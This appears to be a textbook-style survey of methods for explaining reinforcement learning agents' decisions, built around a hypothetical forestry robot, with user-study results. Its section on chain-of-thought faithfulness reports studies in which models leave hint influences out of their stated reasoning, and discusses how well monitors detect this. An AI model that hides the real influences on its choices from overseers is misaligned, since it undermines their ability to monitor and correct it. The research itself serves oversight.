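Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain an agent's choices using a graph of causes and effects in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. Each node is a variable in the task, and each arrow shows that one variable affects another through a particular action. The chains of arrows end at the variables that earn reward. Their main example is an agent with four actions in a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Building supply depots raises the number of depots, which allows a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings.

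A person draws the arrows by hand. While the agent trains, a program fits an equation to each set of arrows, using only the recorded steps in which the agent took the matching action. To answer "why not B?", the program then works as follows:

1. It fills in the graph with the current values and follows the arrows from the chosen action to the reward.
2. It follows the arrows from action B in the same way, using the equations to calculate the values under which B would be the right choice.
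3. In each chain it keeps the immediate effect of the action and the variables closest to the reward, and drops the steps between.
4. It removes whatever the two chains share and puts the rest into a sentence template.

When someone asks why the StarCraft agent didn't build barracks, the program compares the agent's one supply depot with the three it would need for barracks to be the right choice. Only this value differs, so the program answers that having more depots serves the agent's goal of destroying more units and buildings.

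For the robot, an engineer might draw arrows from each track to travel time and from travel time to an early arrival. If the equations give 12 minutes for the steep track and 30 for the flat one (all the robot's figures are invented), the explanation is, "The steep track takes 12 minutes rather than 30, and the goal is to reach the stand early."

Any error in the graph carries over into the answer. If the engineer forgot the arrow from slope to tipping, training would not add it, because the program fits equations only to existing arrows. The operator would then read a fluent answer that left out the steep track's main drawback. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that needing a ready-made graph is a weakness, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* makes the same criticism.

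They checked their equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. With linear equations, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, 68.4% in Lunar Lander and 56.9% for a two-legged walker, whose continuous range of movements the method can't handle. Even when the predictions are accurate, the explanation may not match the network's reason for acting. The graph describes how actions affect the world, and a network could choose the steep track for some other reason, such as a shadow across the flat one.

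*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) presents a method that learns the causal structure from data instead of using a hand-drawn graph. The method tests whether two variables still vary together after accounting for others, and the number of tests can grow very quickly as variables are added. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) replaces these tests with one statistical model for each ordered pair of variables.

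They run the trained agent for many episodes and translate each moment into a short list of features that experts have chosen, such as the number of barracks on each side. For features *j* and *i*, they fit a model *f* that predicts the next change in *i* from the current level of *j* and all the other features. The model is a sum of many small decision trees, and it gives a range of plausible estimates instead of a single one. The effect of *j* on *i* is

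$$\tau_{ji}=f(\kappa_j=1,\ \kappa_{\text{rest}})-f(\kappa_j=0,\ \kappa_{\text{rest}})$$

where κ stands for the features. For a numerical feature, 0 is its average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. If the middle 95% of the estimates lies entirely on one side of zero, the program draws an arrow from *j* to *i*. A global graph covers all the episodes, while a local graph covers one moment and gives each arrow a weight. With 14 features, building the global graph took half a second, compared with 7 and 21 seconds for two methods that use tests.

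The agent's action can be one of the nodes, with arrows leading into it from the conditions that influenced the choice. (In Madumal and colleagues' graphs, the arrows lead from the action to its effects.) At the fork, an arrow weighted +0.6 might run from the extra length of the flat track to the choice of the steep one, and an arrow weighted −0.2 from the slope to the same choice. The answer would be, "Because the flat track is much longer here. The slope counted against climbing, but less." In a small strategy game, local graphs of this kind predicted the agent's action 86.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. In the simpler task of balancing a pole, the tree was more accurate, at 94.1% compared with 91.4% for the graphs.

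These arrows represent causes only if the list of features includes everything that affects both ends of an arrow. Suppose the robot's headlights come on in rain, and rain makes it avoid slopes. If rain is missing from the list, the graph will probably contain an arrow from the headlights to the flat track, even though switching on the headlights would not keep the robot off the slope. Zhang and colleagues included elapsed time as a feature because events that tend to occur at the same stage of a game can look like cause and effect. They also caution that the graph models the policy's behavior, not its internal computation.

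### Altered situations

Another way to answer the operator is to show her a fork where the robot would have taken the flat track. Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, call this a counterfactual state: the current state, changed as little as possible to make the policy choose a different, specified action. People also explain things this way. For example, they might say that a warehouse robot would have driven straight ahead if a worker hadn't been standing there.

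When the state is a camera image, a program has to create the altered image. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) adapted an image translation technique for this in *GANterfactual-RL*. The technique can turn a horse into a zebra while leaving the background unchanged. They let a trained agent play, adding some random moves to reach more varied situations, and sorted the frames by the action the agent chose. For the robot, one group would contain images of forks where it went up, and another would contain images of forks where it stayed on the flat.

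They then trained two networks together. The generator takes a frame and a desired action and produces an altered frame. The discriminator tries to tell real frames from generated ones, and it also estimates which action the agent would choose in each frame. The generator's training minimizes a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_G=\mathcal{L}_{adv}+\lambda_{cls}\,\mathcal{L}_{cls}^{a'}+\lambda_{rec}\,\mathcal{L}_{rec},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{rec}=\mathbb{E}\bigl\|s-G(G(s,a'),a)\bigr\|_1$$

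The first term is high when the discriminator identifies the altered frame as fake, so it pushes the images towards realism. The second is high when the discriminator's estimate differs from the desired action *a′*. The third is high when converting the altered frame back to the original action *a* gives a result far from the original frame *s*, which discourages needless changes. The two λs set the weights of the second and third terms.

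The operator might see an image of her own fork with a deep gully added across the steep track, captioned "Here the robot would take the flat track." An engineer can check the caption by running the policy on the image. If the steep track's value falls from 6.0 to 4.2 while the flat track's stays at 5.0, the caption is correct.

That check is essential because, across five agents in Pac-Man and Space Invaders, only 46% to 70% of the images made the agent choose the intended action. With Olson and colleagues' earlier method, 17% to 28% did. One likely reason for the failures is that the generator trains against the discriminator's estimate of the agent's choice, which can be wrong. Since each image took about a hundredth of a second to generate, a display could discard the ones that fail without much delay.

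A state that passes the check may still be impossible. The realism term rewards resemblance to frames the agent has seen, but an image can look right in every part and still show a steep track deep in snow beside a bare, flat one. The policy might well choose the flat track there, but the operator would learn about a place that cannot exist. Huber and colleagues' own check has a related problem. Their agents normally receive four successive frames, which reveal movement, but the generator produces only one, so the check feeds in four copies of it, which show no movement.

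A single image also shows only one of many changes that would have altered the robot's choice. A fallen tree, like the gully, might have turned the robot back, and the operator could not tell from either picture whether the obstacle matters because of the delay or the danger of tipping.

### Simulated trips

The robot can show the operator what would have happened on the flat track by simulating the trip. This requires a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes one that learns alongside the policy. The program starts at the fork, forces the robot's first action to be "flat track", and uses the model to predict the next state. From there, the policy picks each action and the model predicts each resulting state until the simulated robot arrives. The program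 then does the same for the steep track and compares the two trips. The answer might be, "The flat track takes 30 minutes with almost no tilt, while the steep track takes 12 minutes with a tilt of up to 20 degrees."

Each prediction is the input to the next, so errors build up as the simulation gets longer. At ten decisions a second, the climb takes 7,200 steps and the flat route 18,000. If one predicted step in 10,000 goes badly wrong, independently of the others, the simulated climb has about a 49% chance of avoiding any such error, and the flat route about 17%. The model is also likely to be least accurate on the route the operator is asking about, because a robot that usually climbs at forks like this one has little experience of the alternative.

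Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, argue that a user who proposes an action already has a good idea of its result. What she lacks is an understanding of how the world would have to differ for the agent to choose it. They therefore add a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from a later state and the action between them:

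$$\Pr(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\ \text{(forward)},\qquad \Pr(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)\ \text{(reverse)}$$

Both models learn from the same recordings of the agent's experience, but the reverse model receives them in reverse order and without the rewards. To explain a rejected action, the forward model predicts where that action would lead, and the reverse model predicts the state the agent would have come from. Suppose that in training the robot took the flat track mostly when a barrier closed the steep one. The operator would then see the fork with a barrier across the steep track. If she wants the robot to take the flat track, she can put a barrier there without retraining the robot.

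The image looks like one of the altered situations above, but it comes from a different process. The reverse model learns which situations usually came before an action. Its training does not test whether the policy would choose that action in the predicted state, and the model does not search for the smallest change.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on four agents that made coffee in a simple grid world. They trained each agent in a world that never changed, then moved, blocked or removed an object, so there was only one "expected" world to show. The method would be harder to apply to a robot trained on thousands of forks, which has no single expected fork. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse model's predictions depend on how well the agent and forward model have learned, and that situations far from the agent's usual routes might need extra exploration during training.

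### Influence predictors

The methods described so far leave out the agent's past experience of what is good or bad about each route. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, recover some of this experience by training extra networks, called influence predictors, alongside the policy, with one for each source of reward, such as a goal or a flight of stairs. The agent's own network still makes all the decisions, so its designers don't have to rebuild it around separate values as they would for reward decomposition, but they do need access to every step of its training.

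Each predictor learns from the steps the agent takes, but receives only the rewards from its own source *c*, with any minus signs removed:

$$U_c(s_t,a_t)=\left|r^{c}_{t+1}\right|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

The result measures how relevant that source is to an action, regardless of whether it attracts or repels the agent. When the operator asks about the flat track, the program uses a simulator or a world model to generate the rest of the trip for each track. It averages each predictor's values over each trip and reports the sources whose averages differ. One template reads, "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." The template's author chose the word "fear" to describe a difference between two averages.

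Suppose the stand has an average influence of 7 along the steep track and 4 along the flat one, and tipping over has an average influence of 2 along the steep track and 0.6 along the flat one. The answer would be, "The flat track passes through areas where the stand has less influence. The steep track passes closer to places where the robot could tip over." This gives one reason for taking the steep track and one against, but doesn't explain why the stand outweighed the danger. The influences don't add up to the 6.0 and 5.0 that the policy compared.

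Like HRA, the formula assumes that the agent will go on to pursue source *c* alone. If *c* is a penalty, that means heading straight for the danger. Suppose the penalty for tipping is 20 and the robot is on a firm, wide track beside a ravine. The action that would take it over the edge has an influence of 20, and an action that brings it to the edge has an influence of 0.9 × 20 = 18. The robot may never go over the edge under its actual policy, so its expected penalty could be 0. The predictor therefore measures how close the danger is, which an operator could easily mistake for how likely it is.

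Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how well the predictors reflect the policy in a small grid world. For each action, they subtracted the negative influences from the positive ones. The action with the highest result matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on the same influences reached 76%. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was above a set threshold. They consider this a high degree of faithfulness, but in roughly a quarter of all states, the action derived from the predictors differed from the one the explanation is meant to justify. A cautious designer would have the display withhold the explanation in those cases.

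Averaging over a trip can also hide a short stretch of danger. If one state in 30 on the flat track has a tipping influence of 18 and the rest have none, the average is the 0.6 in the example. That is well below the steep track's steady 2, so the flat track looks safer even though it contains the worst spot. For more complex tasks, Alabdulkarim and colleagues use a version that finds the strongest influence during the action and the next five steps. This would catch the bad spot if it were just past the fork, but not if it were near the stand.

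## Explanations in words and whether they are faithful

Most of the sentences on the robot's display have so far come from templates, but a neural network can also compose whole sentences. The network may have learned from people who explained their own moves in the same task, or it may be a language model that puts the output of explanation tools into words. It may also be the agent itself, if the agent is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Any of these networks could produce "I took the steep track because it is faster" whether or not speed affected the robot's choice.

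### Learned rationales

*Rationalization* (2017) treated explanation as translation from an agent's state and action into a sentence a person might say. Its test case was Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river of drifting logs. Twelve players thought aloud as they played, and the researchers turned their comments into a grammar that generated artificial training sentences.

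Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained a network on players' spoken explanations of their moves. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds while the player explained it aloud, and software transcribed the explanation for the player to correct. Sixty players explained over 2,000 moves in total. The network took the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left as input, and learned to write a reason word by word. One version received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, and another received the whole board.

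The two versions could produce different explanations for the same move. When the frog stepped right, the first version's explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front, while the second's was that the frog was now more central and would have more time to react to a car from either side.

In one study, 128 people watched five moves and rated three reasons for each: one from the network, a good one from a human player, and a random one from the collection. The network's reasons scored well above the random ones and below the good human ones. In a second study, with 65 people, 48 said the longer, whole-board reasons gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 preferred the shorter ones. Human players had made the rated moves, so the scores show only that the sentences were plausible reasons for a move, not whether they matched an agent's decision process. Ehsan and colleagues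 acknowledge that their rationales do not necessarily reveal that process, and suggest adding other methods when people need a more technical explanation.

Suppose foresters drive the robot in a simulator and, when they reach a fork in wet conditions, say, "I stay off the slope because the clay gives way." The network trained on their explanations will learn to write this when the robot takes the flat track in the rain. The network receives only the state and the action, so it would write the same sentence for a robot that avoided the slope because of the wet ground and one that avoided it because of a shadow.

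### Language models that call explanation tools

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, connect a language model to explanation methods like those in the last two sections. Their system gives five sets of instructions to a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, so that it can play five roles. It handles a question as follows:

1. A coordinator reads the question, picks an explanation tool and fills in the settings, such as the time and the action in question.
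2. The tool does the calculation. It can compute Shapley values for the inputs, split the expected return by reward type and over time, or simulate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.
3. If the tool needs new code, a coder writes it and an evaluator checks that it does what the user asked. If it fails, a debugger sends advice back to the coder, for up to ten attempts.
4. An explainer receives the resulting plots, a description of the system and a length limit, and writes the answer.

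The question "Why not the flat track?" would go to the simulation tool, with the flat track as the forced action. "Does time matter more than tipping here?" would go to the tool that splits the return. The coder would first rewrite the designer's reward function to return a separate number for each type of reward.

Users can also ask about behavior in loose terms, such as "more conservative". The coordinator turns the phrase into a number α and adjusts the agent's recorded actions:

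$$a^{\text{new}}_{t}=a^{\text{new}}_{t-1}+\alpha\left(a^{\text{prev}}_{t}-a^{\text{new}}_{t-1}\right)$$

The actions marked "prev" are the ones the agent originally took. If the robot went from 1 to 2 meters per second and stayed there, a conservative version with α = 0.3 would reach 1.3 after one step and 1.51 after two. This definition suits pumps, which Kim and colleagues used in their tests. An operator at the fork who asks for something more conservative probably means the flat track, but she would see the same climb with gentler acceleration.

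The test system was a simulation of four connected water tanks, in which the agent sets the voltage of two pumps to keep the water at target levels. On 90 questions, repeated ten times, GPT-4.1 picked the right type of tool 97.5% of the time when its instructions included examples and 96.6% when they didn't. The smallest model tested scored 88.7% and 85.0%. GPT-4.1 also filled in all the settings correctly.

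These figures measure whether a question reached the right tool, not whether the answer was true. Kim and colleagues assessed the written answers only by discussing examples, so they don't report how often the explainer misreads a plot. They also instruct the explainer to relate each result to how the system works, so it may add claims that no tool calculated. If the robot's display read, "The flat track has a lower tipping penalty because wet clay loses its grip", the lower penalty would come from the tool, but the claim about clay would come from the language model's general knowledge. Showing the tool's numbers next to the sentence would help the operator see which parts the tool calculated.

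A language model can also explain an agent without any such tools. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a compact summary of an agent's observed states and actions. In their user studies, the explanations were as helpful as a human expert's. Like the Frogger ratings, this result is evidence about the reader's experience, and a helpful explanation can still be wrong about the agent.

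### Agents that write out their reasoning

A language model can serve as the policy, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The model receives the state as text and answers with an action, and reinforcement learning can improve it using rewards from the environment. Such agents often write out some reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they give the action. A language model produces each word from the text before it, so the reasoning becomes part of the input to the choice of action, unlike a Frogger rationale, which comes after the move and can't influence it.

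Suppose the manufacturer replaced the robot's network with a language model. At the fork, the model might write, "The steep track saves 18 minutes. The tilt reaches 20 degrees, which is within limits. Take the steep track", and then steer the robot uphill.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested how much an agent's actions depend on the reasoning it writes. Their agents had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Occasional announcements named a file whose lock had switched but didn't give the new setting, so the agent had to work it out from the history. When Qwen3-8B, a small language model, acted without writing any reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With reasoning, the figure was between 1.4% and 2.3%. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length did not bring this benefit, and neither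 did an accurate table of the locks.

They also replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different. The agent acted on the replacement even though its own history contradicted it, so the text helped determine the action in this task.

Old reasoning was a poor guide once the situation had changed. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly stated that a file was unlocked, and an announcement then switched the lock. Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of these cases without fresh reasoning and in 21 with it. Reasoning that the robot produced at the bottom of the slope could be just as out of date if the display still shows it when the robot is halfway up.

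### Testing the stated reasons

Reasoning that affects an action can still leave out other things that affected it. Written reasoning is faithful if its steps match the ones the model used. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers usually look for inconsistencies in behavior because the model's own steps are hard to inspect directly. A common test is to change something that should affect the decision and check whether it appears in the stated reason.

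Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, did this in its 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Its researchers added six types of hints to multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports their results and applies the same six types to 12 models with publicly available weights. His procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
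2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

$$\text{Faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced cases}}$$

Suppose testers show the robot 100 forks where it takes the steep track, then add the line, "The last operator preferred the flat track." The robot switches to the flat track at 40 of them, and its reasoning mentions the last operator at 10 of those 40, so the faithfulness rate is 25%. At the other 30, the reasoning might cite wet ground, although the ground was just as wet before the testers added the line.

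According to Young, Anthropic's researchers measured faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a reader could not take detail as a sign of accuracy. Training that rewarded correct outcomes improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains leveled off. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. This last result matters most for reinforcement learning agents, because a reward that depends only on the outcome gives a model no direct incentive to describe accurately how it got there.

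Young's own rates are higher, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with 69.7% overall. Model size predicted the rate poorly, but the type of hint made a large difference. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of the cases it influenced, the professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer before in 35.5%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. The judge alone can change the score considerably. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked seventh of the 12 models under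 one judge, with 68.3%, and first under another, with 98.9%. A manufacturer's claim of "90% faithful reasoning" would therefore mean very little without a description of the hints and the scoring.

An operator may never see the reasoning, because many systems show only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B's answers never contained them, although its reasoning did in 93.0% of cases. A long text may contain words like "consistent" or "evaluation" for unrelated reasons, so these figures probably overstate how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Still, the gap is large enough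 that a robot's designer should keep the full reasoning available, not just a one-line summary.

Stated reasoning can also contradict the decision that follows it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and write down their estimated chance of winning, the chance they would need to justify staying in, a rule and a decision. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed 16.7%. Its own rule was to raise whenever the estimate exceeded the required chance by more than five points, but it only called because it judged the hand marginal. Wang counted 218 such errors, and in all but one the decision was too cautious. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically reduced these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

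The step from decision to action was much more reliable. When models labeled their decision, the action differed from it only 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a program had to find the decision in ordinary prose, the apparent mismatch for the two models it could read was between 22% and 26%, mainly because the text discussed several moves and the program often picked the wrong one. If a robot wrote its estimates, rule and decision on separate labeled lines, a program could catch such contradictions before the robot moved, but it would not detect a hint that the robot left out.

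### How much written reasoning is worth as evidence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that strict faithfulness is too high a standard. It asks instead whether the reasoning contains enough information to monitor a model in practice. METR treats the text as a scratchpad. If a model can't do something without writing down intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in the text in some form, even if the model gives a false account of where they came from.

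To test this, METR gave models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, and others required work, such as solving a brainteaser in an email and adding 4. The problems weren't multiple choice, so a model was unlikely to guess the answer. In 21,272 runs with clues that a model could use only by reasoning in writing, METR found three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

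Another language model then read the reasoning without seeing the clue and tried to tell whether the first model had used one. It identified 99.3% of the runs in which the first model had used a clue, and about 99% even when the clue was trivial. These results are strong evidence that unfaithful reasoning can still reveal that a model used a clue. But METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt might also have made them mention the clues more often.

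The detector also had an advantage that an operator at the fork would lack. A correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when it comes with no real derivation, but "The ground is wet, so I took the flat track" looks like a good reason even if the last operator's preference determined the choice. Choosing between two tracks may also take so little work that the model doesn't need to write anything down, and METR often found low strict faithfulness with trivial clues. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be more informative about a route the robot had to plan in several stages than about a single turn.

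False alarms would be a problem too. METR's detector wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without a clue. If an unstated influence decided 100 out of every 100,000 of the robot's choices, a detector this accurate would catch about 99 of those 100 but also raise about 3,800 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 39 would be correct.

The opposing view is that people will treat the text as an explanation whatever its limits. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, the field closest to the forestry robot, 17 of 27 did so. Young also cites experiments on models' internal activity, which found that models often settled on an answer early and kept writing. Text written after that point, like a Frogger rationale, gives reasons for a choice already made.

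A developer also cannot assume that a good result for one model will hold for its successor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people or programs were less able to detect misbehavior from its reasoning.

The two positions are compatible if readers treat what the text mentions differently from what it omits. If the robot's reasoning mentions that it ignored a tilt sensor, the operator has good reason to stop it and check the sensor. If the reasoning mentions only wet ground, that is a hypothesis about why the robot chose the flat track, like an interpretation of a saliency map. An engineer can test it by rerunning the decision with a dry-ground reading. If the robot still takes the flat track, wet ground was not necessary for the choice. If it switches to the steep track, the ground did matter, but something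 the reasoning omitted may have mattered too.

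## What explanations do for the people who read them

Suppose the robot's display gives a faithful explanation: "Steep track, to save time, despite a higher expected penalty for tipping." The operator may find it clear and still misjudge what the robot will do at the next fork. The explanation may also make her trust the robot more on a day when the slope is too wet to climb. Researchers have to test explanations on people to learn what effect they have, and most don't. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du et al., 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, only 16 of which included a user study.

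### Four outcomes

Those studies measure some mixture of four things:

- **Satisfaction:** how highly people rate the explanation, usually by agreeing or disagreeing with statements about it on a scale from 1 to 5.
- **Prediction:** whether people can say what the agent will do next. Some studies test a related kind of understanding, such as whether people can tell what the agent is trying to achieve.
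- **Self-reported trust:** how far people say they would rely on the agent.
- **Appropriate reliance:** whether people follow the agent only when they should.

An operator mainly needs the fourth, but the first and third are much easier to measure. Self-reported trust is especially hard to interpret. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the trust scores in an earlier experiment with human-robot teams did not show whether people trusted the system because they understood it.

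Researchers also tend to count more trust as a success, despite Lee and See's advice to designers. Singh and colleagues randomly assigned 37 people to see their world-model explanations and 33 to see none. The researchers predicted that the explanations would help people recognize why an agent had failed and would also raise their trust in it. These two outcomes can conflict. An operator who learns that the robot fell because it can't recognize wet clay should trust it less in the rain.

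To measure reliance, a study has to include cases where the agent is wrong, and the researchers have to know which ones they are. They can then calculate two error rates:

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong choices followed}}{\text{all wrong choices}},\qquad \text{under-reliance}=\frac{\text{right choices overruled}}{\text{all right choices}}$$

Suppose the robot proposes a track at 100 forks and is right at 80 of them. With only two tracks, overruling a wrong choice gives a right one, and the reverse. An operator might behave as follows (the numbers are invented):

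| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices followed, out of 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong choices followed, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Right decisions in total, out of 100 | 76 | 80 |

With the explanations, her total score rises from 76 to 80, but the robot would have reached 80 without her. Her under-reliance falls from 20% to 5%, while her over-reliance doubles from 40% to 80%. If the robot's wrong choices are climbs that end with it on its side, she now allows 16 accidents instead of 8. A study that reported only her total score, or only how often she followed the robot, would not show this.

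### Understanding what the agent does

Madumal and colleagues measured several of these outcomes separately when they tested their causal-graph explanations on 120 people who watched an agent play StarCraft II. Participants rated their satisfaction after every video, predicted the agent's next action in a separate phase, and rated their trust at the end. Each correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong answer earned 0, for a maximum of 16.

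Under this scoring, a person who always admitted ignorance would get 8 points, while one who guessed every time and was right three times out of eight would get only 6. Half of the predictions involved causal chains that participants had already seen, but with different values, so remembering an earlier answer wasn't enough. People who received the causal explanations did better than those who received either of two baseline kinds.

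*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested how well 124 people understood an agent they watched play a simple strategy game. Each person saw no explanation, saliency maps, reward decomposition bars showing the expected reward of each type, or both maps and bars. People who saw both scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), and the difference between these groups accounts for about 12% of the variation in their scores. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored significantly higher than those who didn't. The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086), accounting for about 2% of the variation.

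In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants judged which rewards mattered more to an agent in Pac-Man and in a highway driving task. Reward decomposition also did well here, improving judgments in both tasks. Clips of important moments, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, helped only in Pac-Man, and adding them to reward decomposition was no better overall than reward decomposition alone. The combination may have helped in the driving task when two rewards differed only slightly, but participants were still right only 55% of the time in those cases.

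People also get better at reading explanations with practice. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), an early Pac-Man study of saliency maps, participants' accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. A short online study may therefore underestimate what an operator could learn from a display she uses every day.

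Huber and colleagues tested their altered game images with three Pac-Man agents that had different rewards. One earned the most by eating ghosts that had turned blue, one earned points only for power pills, and one earned points for every step it stayed alive. Participants saw five important moments from each agent's games and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They got one point per agent if they picked the right object and no wrong ones.

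The 30 people who saw no altered images averaged 0.8 points out of 3. The 28 who saw images from Olson and colleagues' earlier method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw the new images averaged 1.65. The difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant (p = 0.001), even though only about half of the new images would have made the agent change its action.

Some of the difference may have come from who was left in each group. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group and excluded, among others, anyone who never looked at the altered images. The group without images couldn't lose anyone to that rule and kept all 30, while the group with the new images lost seven. The remaining 23 may have been more careful than average. They also began with the most favorable attitude towards AI.

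A study of understanding should also check whether people understand the agent or only the explanation. Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree that imitates a Ms. Pac-Man agent and asked them to work out the next action. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's output, even where the tree and the agent disagreed, so the test measured whether people could follow the tree's branches, not whether they could predict the agent.

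### Identifying an agent's goal

In a harder test, Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people moments from the game, each with an explanation of one agent's decision, and asked which goal that agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation and stated their confidence in each answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

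| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

The last two columns combine "confident" and "very confident". Across all four kinds, 38% of these answers were right, compared with 31% of the rest, so confidence was only a weak sign of accuracy. It was most informative for the video, where accuracy rose from 31% among "unconfident" answers to 60% among "very confident" ones, although four of the five "very unconfident" answers were also right. For the sentence describing the next action, confidence was misleading, since "very confident" answers were right 21%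 of the time and "unconfident" ones 29%.

People's opinions of the explanations were also a poor guide to how many questions they answered correctly. They rated their understanding of the next-action sentence at 3.50 out of 5 and of the video at 3.56, though the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The chart of expected rewards came second in accuracy but last in every rating. A manufacturer that asked operators which display was clearest might well have chosen the sentence over the chart.

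When people saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for instance, the most common answer was that it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assumed the network looked at whatever a person with the same goal would look at. An operator who sees a bright patch around a fallen branch could make the same mistake.

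These results don't rank the methods in general, because SARFA and the next-action sentence explain a single action and are at a disadvantage when the question is about long-term goals. With the video, people may have recognized the goal simply from watching the agent play. The study didn't compare the video with ordinary game footage, so it is unclear how much of the 53% came from choosing a similar moment. The chart's accuracy came largely from one goal, losing a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so they could identify it from the minus signs.

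The participants were also members of the public who spent about 14 minutes on the survey, and several said the task or the explanations confused them. Trained operators would probably do better, though it is less clear that training would fix overconfidence.

### What a small group's ratings can show

Several studies report much happier readers. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) compared a text-based system with PolicyExplainer, an interactive display that answers "why", "why not" and "when" questions with diagrams. Ten computer science graduate students used both. All ten gave the diagrams 6 or 7 out of 7 for being easy to understand and for increasing their trust, and the text answers scored significantly lower on both. Several participants gave up on the text. In completed trials, "why" questions took an average of 98 seconds with text and 40 with diagrams.

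But the participants decided when they had understood an answer, and nobody tested whether they were right. PolicyExplainer's answers come from a decision tree that approximates the policy. If the tree had misrepresented the policy, the diagrams would have looked just as clear, and the ratings could have been just as high.

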